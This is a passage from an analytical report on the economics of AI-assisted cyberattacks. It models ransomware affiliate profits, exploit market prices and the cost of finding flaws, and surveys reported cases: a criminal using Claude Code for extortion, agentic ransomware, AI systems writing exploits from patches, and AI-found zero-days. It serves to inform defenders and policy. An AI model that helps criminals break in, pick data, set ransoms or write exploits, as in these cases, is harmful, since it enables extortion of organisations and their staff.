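Estimates of how many victims pay probably differ partly because some count organisations and others count attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of the organisations Semperis surveyed had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If an organisation has a 28% chance of paying after each attack, it has a 63% chance of paying at least once in three attacks (1 − 0.72³). Payment sizes differ mainly because the sources cover different victims. Organisations with a security leader to answer a survey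 are presumably larger than many of the victims whose payments Chainalysis traces.

The Chainalysis figures also suggest that small ransoms became rarer. Its payment rate for 2024 was 63.8%, according to Computing. If the two years are comparable, victims made about a third fewer payments in 2025, and the average payment was 40% to 50% larger. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that the median rose from $12,738 to $59,556, almost a fivefold increase. One would expect the median to rise this much faster than the average if many of the smallest payments had disappeared. Unlike the Chainalysis figures, S-RM's cases suggest that victims became more willing to pay, since its payment rate rose from 14% to 24%.

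### What an affiliate has to spend

In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit, once the most widely used ransomware service, and published the database behind its affiliate portal. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed the records, which run from December 2024 to April 2025. They traced the ransom payments on the Bitcoin blockchain and found that 19% to 20% of each went to addresses controlled by the operator. The rest probably went to the affiliate.

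The leak also shows how little most affiliates earn. LockBit had 75 registered users and had labelled 62 of them "newbie". It was running a recruitment programme that anyone could join for $777. The database contained 208 negotiation chats, but only 19 of the payment addresses mentioned in them received money. Those addresses took in 6.77 bitcoin, or about $700,000 at the exchange rate implied by the paper's other figures. After the operator's cut, that averages about $7,500 per registered user over four and a half months, but most users probably earned nothing, since only 19 addresses were paid.

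These figures are low partly because LockBit was in decline. Police seized its systems in 2024, and average takings per attack fell from about $53,000 in 2020–2023 to $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, according to estimates collected by Murray and colleagues. The Bitcoin total also leaves out ransoms paid in Monero, a harder-to-trace cryptocurrency. Some affiliates offered victims a discount of around 20% for using it.

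Access to networks is cheap. Chainalysis put the average price at $439, down from about $1,400, according to The Record. The security training organisation SANS gives an average of $671 for 2025. Brokers who sell access received about $14 million that year, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. That figure understates how much access affiliates use, because some break in themselves, but it fits the view that access is plentiful.

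None of these sources records how many hours an affiliate spends on a victim. This is a serious gap, because AI would help by saving those hours. The calculation below assumes 100 hours per victim.

### One affiliate's year

An affiliate's yearly profit is roughly

*(H / h) × (p × s × R − c)*

where *H* is the hours worked in a year, *h* the hours per victim, *p* the share of victims who pay, *s* the share of the ransom that the affiliate keeps, *R* the ransom and *c* the other costs per victim.

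Suppose an affiliate works 2,000 hours a year, 28% of victims pay, and the typical ransom is $60,000. If the operator takes 20% and launderers take 10% of the rest, the affiliate keeps $43,200 of each ransom. Suppose also that each purchased access costs $500 and one in four leads to a full attack, so access costs $2,000 per victim. An attack then brings in about $12,100 on average, leaving a profit of about $10,100.

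Suppose AI explores the network and sorts stolen files ten times faster, cutting that work from 60 of the 100 hours to 6, and costs $100 per victim.

| | Hours per victim | Victims per year | Share paying | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 28% | $202,000 |
| With AI | 46 | 43 | 28% | $435,000 |
| With AI that also takes on 20 hours of negotiating | 28 | 71 | 28% | $714,000 |
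| With AI, but half as many victims pay | 46 | 43 | 14% | $172,000 |

In this example AI more than doubles the affiliate's profit, as long as victims keep paying. Almost all the gain comes from saving time. If AI saved no time but found documents that raised every ransom by 10%, it would add only about $24,000.

The last row shows the possible effect of saturation. If the extra attacks led more organisations to refuse to pay, and the payment rate fell below about 16%, the affiliate would earn less than before AI. An affiliate who continued without AI would earn even less, about $81,000. Victims would also be worse off, because they would face more than twice as many attacks.

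The results depend heavily on who the victims are. At LockBit's average of about $3,400 per negotiation chat, the same affiliate would make $9,000 a year without AI and $15,000 with it. A single ransom at the median in the Sophos survey would bring in about $550,000, more than two and a half times the annual profit in the first row. Saving time multiplies whatever an affiliate makes from each victim, so it is worth most to affiliates who already choose victims and negotiate well.

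### Why ransomware gangs might not change much

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, writing for RUSI, doubt that criminals will rush to adopt AI. They argue that most cybercriminals are followers who use what works and see little reason to redesign it. New methods take time and may fail, so criminals innovate mainly when better defences or some other change has cut into their income.

Ransomware is their main example. When it became a major criminal business in the late 2010s, it mostly relied on techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. The important changes were in how criminals ran the business. Gangs specialised, took payment in cryptocurrency and moved on to larger victims. They also assigned people to each victim to decide what to steal and how much to demand, and built brand names so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain.

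Lyne and MacColl add that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited, because so many organisations have weak security. AI that finds new flaws would only add to this supply. In 2023 the Cl0p group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files, and stole data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. The group then showed signs of struggling to manage them all. Lyne and MacColl expect criminals to keep experimenting with AI agents, but not to adopt them widely unless existing methods become much less profitable.

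### If handling victims is the bottleneck

The claim that victims are plentiful is well supported, but their abundance makes AI more valuable to affiliates. Because there is a backlog of unused accesses, an affiliate who saves 50 hours on one attack can spend them on the next victim. If access were scarce, the affiliate might have nobody else to attack. Cl0p would have had less trouble after MOVEit if a model could have read the stolen files and answered a thousand companies at once.

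Reading stolen files has also become more important. Of the victims in S-RM's cases, 69% had mostly usable backups, and criminals had stolen data in 80% of its ransomware incidents, according to DLA Piper. A victim who can restore the files may still pay to keep them private, but the affiliate has to know what is in them. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit's affiliates already cited victims' insurance contracts and bank balances when negotiating ransoms. The Enron test showed that language models can do this sort of reading for a few dollars per employee.

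Much of the negotiation is routine too. Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages in 51 chats by topic and reconstructed a typical sequence. Besides prices and threats, the most common topics included free test decryptions, instructions for unlocking files, and waiting for the technical team to send the decryption program. LockBit warned victims that a reply might take several hours because of time zones. A chatbot could write most of these messages at any hour.

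Affiliates have reason to keep a person involved in bargaining, because conceding a discount too early can cost them tens of thousands of dollars. Of the organisations in the Sophos survey that paid, 51% had negotiated the price down. Some pressure tactics also require physical action or a convincing phone call. In the Semperis survey, 37% of organisations said attackers had threatened employees' families or friends, and 23% reported swatting, a false emergency call that sends police to someone's home. If victims become harder to persuade, the share of the work that AI can't do may grow.

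Lyne and MacColl's condition for change may also be partly met already. Total ransomware income has held up, but the average claimed attack earned about a third less in 2025. Affiliates at the lower end, such as LockBit's newcomers, have good reason to try something else. Trying AI takes much less investment than the innovations Lyne and MacColl describe, because an affiliate can test a coding agent on one victim for the price of a subscription and keep using the same malware, operator and launderer.

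Their history of ransomware can also support the opposite forecast. Ransomware became lucrative when gangs began assigning people to individual victims, which made each attack more profitable but limited how many they could run. AI could reduce the working time each victim takes without changing the business in any other way.

### What people did in the AI-assisted attacks

Anthropic disclosed the best-known early case in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* calls this automated end-to-end ransomware attacks, although the criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. The criminal directed the campaign and gave Claude standing instructions on which methods to use. Claude helped to break in, chose which data to take, analysed victims' finances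 to decide how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. It therefore did work that Lyne and MacColl see as the bottleneck. Some demands exceeded $500,000, though victims may have paid less or nothing.

In the same year, researchers at New York University built a laboratory prototype that ran without a human operator once started. In *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a language model examined a computer, picked out sensitive files, wrote the malicious code and composed a ransom note that referred to the victim's own data. One run cost about $0.70. The researchers designed the tasks in advance and placed the program on the machine. The prototype did not have to break in, spread through a network, evade security software, negotiate or collect money, so it left out most of an affiliate's work. It is good evidence that writing the malware and the note can be very cheap, but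 both were already a small part of the cost.

JADEPUFFER, a 2026 operation that the security company Sysdig described as agentic ransomware, targeted real databases. Lyne and MacColl point out that a human still selected the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage. Choosing victims takes judgement, and some of the human's work grows with each victim. If the human has to watch each attack, AI saves effort but may not let the same person run many more at once.

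The most detailed evidence of how a person and a model might divide the work comes from attacks on British schools in September 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of one group of schools and used it to reach others. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, inferred from the timing of the commands that a person was choosing each step and a model was dealing with errors. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, however much of the command had changed. Moving to a new task took minutes, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do. Baciu's team never saw the attacker's computer and couldn't rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot.

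Even if the inference is right, the visible time saving is small. The timing analysis covers nine retries, and if a person would have needed ten minutes for each, AI saved less than an hour and a half. The affiliate may have used AI for many other things that left no trace, but this case doesn't show that it cut the work in half. Apart from the encryption program, the affiliate used only ordinary Windows tools and publicly available software, so had not needed AI to invent anything.

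A month later, a gang apparently had so many victims that its members had to postpone collecting a ransom. Guy Segal, head of the Israeli security company Sygnia, said that a US firm had agreed to pay, but the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently" (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026).

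This account would be a striking example of working time as the limit, but it comes from one executive describing one victim, and it contains no evidence that the gang used AI. The gang's reply is also odd, because accepting a ransom, worth $43,200 to the affiliate in the worked example, should take far less time than another intrusion. The gang may have been badly organised, or waiting for the operator to supply a decryption program. If AI did cause the backlog, it had sped up break-ins more than the work that follows them.

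For the same report, Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches in October 2026, many of them between 30% and 100%, but these breaches include much more than ransomware. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents compared with a year earlier. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones did not rise. If AI were helping attackers break into many more systems while the number of people able to exploit that access stayed the same, minor intrusions would rise faster than serious ones, much as Rapid7 found.

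### Is AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks?

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a much larger claim about AI and ransomware. The claim came from a survey by Semperis, which sells products that protect and restore the systems organisations use to manage logins. The 1,200 IT and security professionals surveyed all worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

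Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", which is a very broad category. In the same survey, 40% of respondents reported an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited the respondent's own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, though Semperis doesn't say that it calculated the headline figure this way. If it did, more than half of the cases involve attackers exploiting the victim's AI. That is a security problem, but it doesn't show that AI made the attackers' own work cheaper.

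It is also unclear whether the 84% figure refers to attacks or victims. Semperis writes of attacks, while CBS News writes of attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed victims. If each organisation had suffered three attacks and was counted if any involved AI, 84% of organisations would be counted even if only 46% of attacks involved AI.

As with fraud, victims are also poorly placed to judge AI's role. Baciu's team had the commands from the 3AM attack and specialists to study them, but still couldn't identify the model or determine exactly how the attacker was using it. In a similar survey of 953 cybersecurity professionals (Proofpoint, *65% of Organisations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective*, 2026), victims mostly credited AI with more convincing lures. Proofpoint sells email security, but its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally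 changed ransomware" (Palmer, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026).

Even an accurate count of AI use would not measure uplift. A large effect should eventually appear in the number of victims or the amount they pay. So far, the data fit a rise in attacks much better than a boom in ransomware profits. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, which could partly reflect AI, but total payments barely moved. No full-year payment total is available for 2026 yet, but in Semperis's surveys the share of organisations that paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026.

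### Whether small victims become profitable

Raz and colleagues suggest that automation could make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the effort. This is again the choice between depth and breadth. We can estimate from the affiliate's accounts how far the minimum ransom might fall.

Suppose an affiliate values an hour of work at $20 and access to small firms costs $400 per completed attack. With the same payment rate and fees as before, a 100-hour attack breaks even at a ransom of about $12,000. If AI cuts the time to 46 hours and costs $100, the break-even ransom falls to $7,000. If an agent does nearly everything and the affiliate works only five hours, it falls to $3,000, which many more businesses could pay.

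An experienced affiliate would still have little reason to attack small victims. In the second row of the earlier table, AI raises the affiliate's earnings to about $217 an hour. At that rate, even a five-hour attack has to bring in a ransom of almost $8,000 to be worth the time. As long as large victims are plentiful, small ones will mainly attract people who can't break into large companies or get much money out of them. AI could therefore turn some of the more capable low-skill attackers into small-scale extortionists, while established affiliates keep pursuing bigger ransoms.

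There is little sign so far of a general move towards small victims. The rise in Chainalysis's median for 2025 suggests the opposite. The median demand in the Sophos surveys fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1.32 million in 2025 and $698,000 in 2026, according to SecureWorld. Attackers could have been choosing smaller organisations, but they may also have lowered their demands because victims were refusing to pay. The 3AM attacks show that affiliates will attack schools, but they also did so before AI.

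### Operators, brokers and affiliates

AI may also change how criminals divide the ransom. Operators earn their 20% partly by supplying malware, but the prototype by Raz and colleagues suggests that affiliates could increasingly generate their own. An affiliate who left the operator would keep 100% of the ransom instead of 80%. In the worked example, this would lower the break-even payment rate from 28% to about 22%, ignoring the cost of running a leak site and a payment system.

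A newcomer without a known name might well fall below that rate, because a victim who pays wants some assurance of getting the files back. Operators don't always provide it, and some victims in the LockBit chats complained that the decryption program didn't work. Affiliates were already willing to switch groups. One had broken into a company as a member of RansomHub and brought the victim's data to LockBit. The market has split into 85 active extortion groups, more than in previous years, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, so few groups can have the reputation that LockBit once had.

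Operators can respond by selling AI themselves, as DragonForce did with its analysis of stolen data. They could also replace affiliates with agents and keep the affiliates' 80% share. But they would then have to take on the affiliates' work, including the oversight that people provided in the JADEPUFFER and 3AM attacks, and more of the risk of arrest. For now, operators would probably lose more if affiliates left than they would gain by replacing them.

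Brokers look more exposed, because access prices had already fallen by more than two-thirds and agents that help novices break into networks will add to the supply. Affiliates who handle twice as many victims will want twice as many accesses, which could support prices, but they can also use the same agents to find their own. Brokers who sell rarer access, such as reliable access to a large and wealthy company, should fare better than those who sell whatever a mass scan finds.

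Established affiliates are likely to gain most at first, because they have a backlog of victims and know how to get paid, but their advantage may not last. Almost anyone could already rent the malware through LockBit's $777 programme, though the results suggest that most newcomers couldn't carry out the rest of the attack. If agents can take over a network for a beginner and negotiate passably, many more of those newcomers will become competitors.

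## Exploit prices and the falling cost of finding flaws

Ransomware affiliates already have a backlog of victims and may have little use for new flaws, but other attackers pay a lot for them. A government that wants to read one diplomat's messages can't pick an easier victim, and the diplomat's phone is probably up to date, so the government may need a new flaw. During 2026, AI models became much better at finding flaws and much cheaper to use for this. That could give such attackers more exploits, let poorer attackers afford them, or help vendors fix flaws before anyone uses them.

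### What a buyer pays for

The main buyers of exploits are intelligence agencies, police forces and the companies that sell them spyware. Many buy through brokers, who find exploits for them and take a commission. Software vendors also pay for flaws through reward schemes called bug bounties, but they want to fix the flaws and don't need an exploit that works secretly for months.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* separates four goods that people often confuse. A defect is a flaw in the code. An exploit primitive is a proven way for an attacker to use that flaw. A chain combines several primitives into a complete break-in. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so breaking into them usually requires a chain. Access is the victim's data or account. Bug bounties pay for defects, governments pay for chains, and some customers pay only for access. Chinese state agencies, for example,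 paid the contractor i-Soon between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

Someone who buys a chain also pays for reliability, stealth and exclusivity. An attacker may get only one attempt at a target, so an exploit that fails half the time is worth much less than half as much as one that always works. Exclusivity matters because each additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploit and report the flaw. Buyers also value exploits differently. One US agency offered the security researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 for a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026).

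### Advertised prices and real sales

The best-known exploit prices are offers. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Apple doubled its top bug bounty to $2 million in 2025 and that bonuses can now raise it above $5 million. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) found criminals asking $105,000 for a flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and $200,000 for one in Microsoft's Exchange email server.

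| Date | Item | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | iPhone exploit for a US government contractor | $250,000 | Reported sale |
| 2014 | Windows exploit for someone already on the machine | $95,000 | Leaked record of a sale |
| 2016 | Unlocking one model of iPhone for the FBI | $900,000 | Reported sale |
| 2020–2025 | Eight exploits stolen from a US defence contractor | $1.3 million in total | Court record |
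| 2024 | iPhone zero-day | $5–7 million | Broker's offer |
| 2025 | Chain of exploits against Apple devices | $2 million before bonuses | Maximum bounty |
| 2026 | Exchange zero-day | $200,000 | Asking price on a forum |

Offers are weak evidence of what buyers pay. A broker can advertise a huge sum, attract attention and reject everything researchers send in. Crowdfense's whole programme was worth $30 million, enough for only four to six iPhone exploits at the advertised price. Sellers' asking prices also come down in negotiation. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015, paid $95,000 for the Windows exploit in the table after the seller asked for $150,000.

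Operation Zero, a Russian broker that has publicly offered up to $20 million for a single exploit, bought the eight stolen exploits for an average of about $162,500 each, less than 1% of that maximum. The highest advertised price is therefore a poor guide to the price of an ordinary sale. These sales don't establish how Operation Zero's payments usually compare with its advertised prices, because the stolen exploits may have been for cheaper targets and the thief selling them could hardly invite competing bids.

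Bounties have a similar gap between the maximum and the average. When Apple raised its top award, it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each.

### From suspicion to usable flaw

Prices also don't show what an exploit costs to produce. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Alfredo Pesoli, Herman Errico and Lorenzo Cavallaro break this work into stages. A candidate report is a suspicion that some code contains a security flaw. A validated finding is a candidate that someone has confirmed. An exploitable flaw is a validated finding that an attacker could plausibly use. Each exploitable flaw costs

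*(G + V + I) / (N × s × e)*

where *G*, *V* and *I* are the total costs of generating candidates, validating them and assessing their impact, *N* is the number of candidates, *s* is the share that are genuine and *e* is the share of genuine flaws that are exploitable.

Suppose a team generates 200 candidates for $10,000, then spends $60,000 validating them and $30,000 assessing the genuine ones. If 10% are genuine and 10% of those are exploitable, the team has spent $100,000 on two exploitable flaws, or $50,000 each. The table shows how the cost per exploitable flaw changes when AI improves different parts of the work. It assumes validation costs $300 per candidate and assessment $1,500 per genuine flaw, as in the first row, except where AI lowers these costs.

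| | Generating | Validating | Assessing | Exploitable flaws | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Free generation | $0 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $45,000 |
| Free generation, but 1,000 candidates for the same 20 genuine flaws | $0 | $300,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $165,000 |
| Twice as many of the 200 candidates are genuine | $10,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 4 | $32,500 |
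| Validation and assessment cost 90% less | $10,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | 2 | $9,500 |

Generating candidate flaws for free cuts the cost of finding a real one by only 10%, and can more than triple it if too many of the candidates are bad. Automating 90% of the validation and assessment cuts it by 81%. In June 2026, Apple capped the number of bug reports that researchers can submit because AI had helped them send more than its reviewers could validate, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

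The formula was designed for defenders, who also have to write, test and release a fix for each flaw. Attackers avoid that expense and can stop once they have one flaw that works. But they must then turn it into an exploit reliable enough to use, which can cost more than everything in the table.

### Firefox and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows how quickly AI has moved through these stages. In early 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability if each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours.

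Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 bugs Claude reported were real, including the other 90. Most of them evidently didn't count as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic had looked mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, which existing tools can confirm automatically. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, are harder to confirm because the program may appear to work normally.

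Claude Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing exploits. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two crude ones. In April Anthropic reported that when it repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times. Both models attacked a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's protections, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Mythos Preview also helped defenders by identifying 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

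Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The model found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the whole search is the relevant cost. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833, excluding the cost of checking it.

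After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but had not managed to exploit any of them. It did write exploits that gave full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the same set-up. For one flaw, it wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. AI was therefore beginning to provide some of the reliability that makes an exploit expensive.

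### 948 exploits in 30 hours

Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the security company XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit chain of three Chrome flaws in six days, and puts the chain's value at $250,000. The researchers were specialists, so this shows what AI can do for experts, not for beginners.

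OpenAI then automated most of the process. In mid-October it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). AI agents proposed 2,308 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,724 and wrote 948 exploits that give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. The agents also drafted fixes, which human researchers reviewed before reporting the flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit.

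OpenAI spent $526 per candidate, almost the same as the $500 in the worked example. Its cost per success was nearly 40 times lower because 41% of its candidates became exploits, whereas only 1% of those in the example were exploitable. The $500 also covered human checking, while OpenAI's $526 paid for agents that tested their own candidates and wrote the exploits.

The $1,280 excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and reviewed its results. These exploits also require an account on the machine, so an outside attacker would need another way in. The Mythos Preview results suggest that breaking in over a network is harder.

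### Why production cost is not price

The most comparable sale in the price table is Hacking Team's Windows exploit, which also worked only for someone who already had access to the machine. It sold for $95,000, about 74 times what OpenAI spent per exploit. But OpenAI could not have sold all 948 exploits at that price, because a buyer who has two or three has little use for more and would worry that other people with a similar model could find the same flaws.

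Pesoli and colleagues write that an exploit's price depends on its production cost, its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, whether the buyer gets exclusive use, the legal risks, and the available alternatives. Cheaper production should reduce the price of exploits that many people can now make. A complete iPhone exploit chain could still become more expensive if AI helps Apple remove the easier flaws first. Prices rose before AI because vendors made their products harder to attack.

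The price of other ways into a network limits what criminals will pay for an exploit. A ransomware affiliate who can buy access to a network for $500 could buy access to 400 networks for the price of the Exchange exploit. To be worth buying, the exploit would have to provide access to more than 400 usable networks, or to much richer victims, before Microsoft fixed the flaw. If it cost $5,000, ten networks would be enough. Cheaper zero-days could therefore attract criminals who had never considered buying one, though the seller might want to use such a cheap and profitable exploit instead of selling it.

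Spyware companies are more obvious beneficiaries because they need a steady supply of zero-days. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, they exploited more zero-days in 2025 than any other type of attacker that Google tracked, including states such as China. The think tank expects AI to make zero-days cheaper and faster to obtain. If that made spyware cheaper, smaller governments and police forces could afford it, and some would gain capabilities they couldn't develop themselves.

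### Zero-days that attackers found with AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the first known case of attackers using a zero-day exploit that they had probably developed with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems, according to The Hacker News (2026). Such an exploit is especially useful to criminals who already have many stolen passwords.

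In November, hackers with suspected links to China used AI agents to attack a university. The agents failed to break in for a day, then exploited a zero-day in a medical-imaging program, according to Zorz's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the program, MONAI Label, had no fixed version and that the agents gained full control of a server.

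Few brokers would have bought an exploit for MONAI Label, because hardly any of their customers would have had a target that used it. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would make obscure software worth attacking. In this case, one victim apparently justified the effort. Attackers who can produce a zero-day when they need it may not have to buy or store one, at least when the victim uses poorly protected software.

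Two cases don't show how common such attacks are. Investigators often have only the finished exploit, and a skilled programmer could have written it without AI. Google described AI's role in the first case as likely.

### When defenders find the same flaw

A zero-day is useful only until someone else finds the flaw and the vendor fixes it. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average, a figure cited in *What Is a Bug Worth?*. If the chance of losing one were the same every year, an agency with a stockpile would lose about 13% of it each year. But the RAND estimate comes from a time when finding flaws took skilled people a lot of work.

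Claudia d'Antoine runs Margin Research, a company in the exploit industry. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that zero-days in heavily examined software should now be called "half-days". The vendor doesn't yet know about a half-day, but its owner has to assume that someone using AI will find it soon. It works as well as any other zero-day for a short time, so buyers have to use it quickly and accept more risk that it will stop working.

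Shorter lives make a stockpile more expensive. An agency that keeps *N* exploits, each of which costs *c* and lasts *L* years on average, has to spend about

*N × c / L*

a year on replacements. Fifty exploits at $1 million each would cost about $7 million a year if they lasted 6.9 years, and $25 million if they lasted two. To keep its spending the same, the agency would need the price to fall to about $290,000. A state could therefore be worse off even if AI made each exploit 50% cheaper.

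An attacker who uses an exploit once and moves on, as Cl0p did with MOVEit, loses much less, because the flaw only has to last days or weeks. Long-term surveillance of the same phones requires an exploit that lasts for years or a supply of new ones.

How quickly defenders use up attackers' zero-days depends partly on how many flaws exist. If the Linux kernel contained 1,200 flaws like the 948 that OpenAI exploited, a flaw that an attacker found at random would have a 79% chance of being one OpenAI had already reported. If it contained 20,000, the chance would be about 5%. The overlap is probably larger in practice because similar models tend to look in the same places. For example, nearly all the penetration testers broke in through the same application.

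Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview had been completely fixed, because Anthropic had people check them before reporting them and vendors then needed time to repair them. Many customers then delay installing the update. *What Is a Bug Worth?* raises the possibility that AI will protect phones and browsers much better than firewalls and similar devices at the edge of company networks. States that rely on flaws in such devices might then be able to use their exploits for longer than states that mainly attack phones.

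### The patching gap

Fixing a zero-day turns it into an n-day, so the same discovery can take an exploit away from a spy agency and give one to a criminal gang. Discoveries are also becoming more frequent. The Hacker News reports that Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and that the number it considered high-risk rose from 131 to 350.

AI makes it much cheaper to turn these disclosures into n-day exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Of the two exploits the researchers described in detail, one cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The same work has traditionally taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

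Attackers have begun to automate this too. According to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026), Google reported in November that it had found an AI system that analyses security fixes and writes exploits for the flaws they reveal. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that attackers had used the system to exploit such flaws without human input.

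Getting an exploit sooner helps attackers most against organisations that patch quickly. Suppose a gang would normally wait a week for an exploit to appear on criminal forums, but AI lets it have one after a day. Suppose also that an organisation is equally likely to patch on any given day.

| Average time to patch | Still exposed after one day | Still exposed after seven days | Increase in available victims |
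|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 1.2 times |
| 5 days | 82% | 25% | 3.3 times |

A gang gains little from having an exploit a week earlier if it attacks organisations that are slow to patch, because most of them would still be exposed a week later. The gain is larger if it targets careful organisations, which may be richer, because it can choose from more than three times as many as it could a week later. It also has fewer competitors during that week, since gangs that wait for a free exploit don't have one yet. The gain will shrink if every gang starts using AI in the same way.

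If n-day exploits become cheaper and more numerous, attacks are unlikely to increase in proportion. The security company VulnCheck tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, but only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities had confirmed attacks by the end of the year, as Pesoli and colleagues note. Some of those exploits were poor AI-written code, and some attacks went undetected. Still, attackers evidently had many more exploits than they wanted to use, which suggests that a lack of exploits was not what limited attacks on most flaws.

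Attackers often exploit the flaws they do want before defenders can react. VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, 29% of which had been exploited on or before the day of disclosure. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* cites an average exploitation time of seven days before disclosure. The two figures are compatible, because a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull the average to before disclosure even if most attacks begin after it. AI-written n-day exploits could speed up only the attacks that begin after disclosure.

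Defenders can shorten the gap by installing updates automatically, though a company that has to test twice as many updates with the same staff may take longer to install them. OpenAI and the network equipment company Cisco have released a tool that aims to protect Linux systems before anyone patches them. It uses AI to write temporary defenses against particular exploits and applies them without interrupting service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). If tools like this spread to the devices that companies patch slowly, mid-tier groups could lose much of the advantage they get from cheaper n-day exploits. Until then, these groups are likely to gain more from the large number of newly disclosed flaws than states with large stockpiles do.

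## States: more operations from the same staff

A ransomware affiliate earns money from attacks and can continue as long as the attacks are profitable. A spy agency gets its money and staff from a government, usually a year at a time, and in return must provide intelligence or the ability to disrupt an opponent. The agency doesn't make a profit, so when AI makes operations cheaper, it can run more of them, attempt harder ones or move people to other work.

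### A fixed staff and a long list of targets

An agency's scarcest resources are people and secrecy. Operators take a long time to train, and analysts have to read what the operators steal, often in a foreign language. Each operation also risks revealing tools and servers that the agency uses elsewhere, so the target has to be worth the risk.

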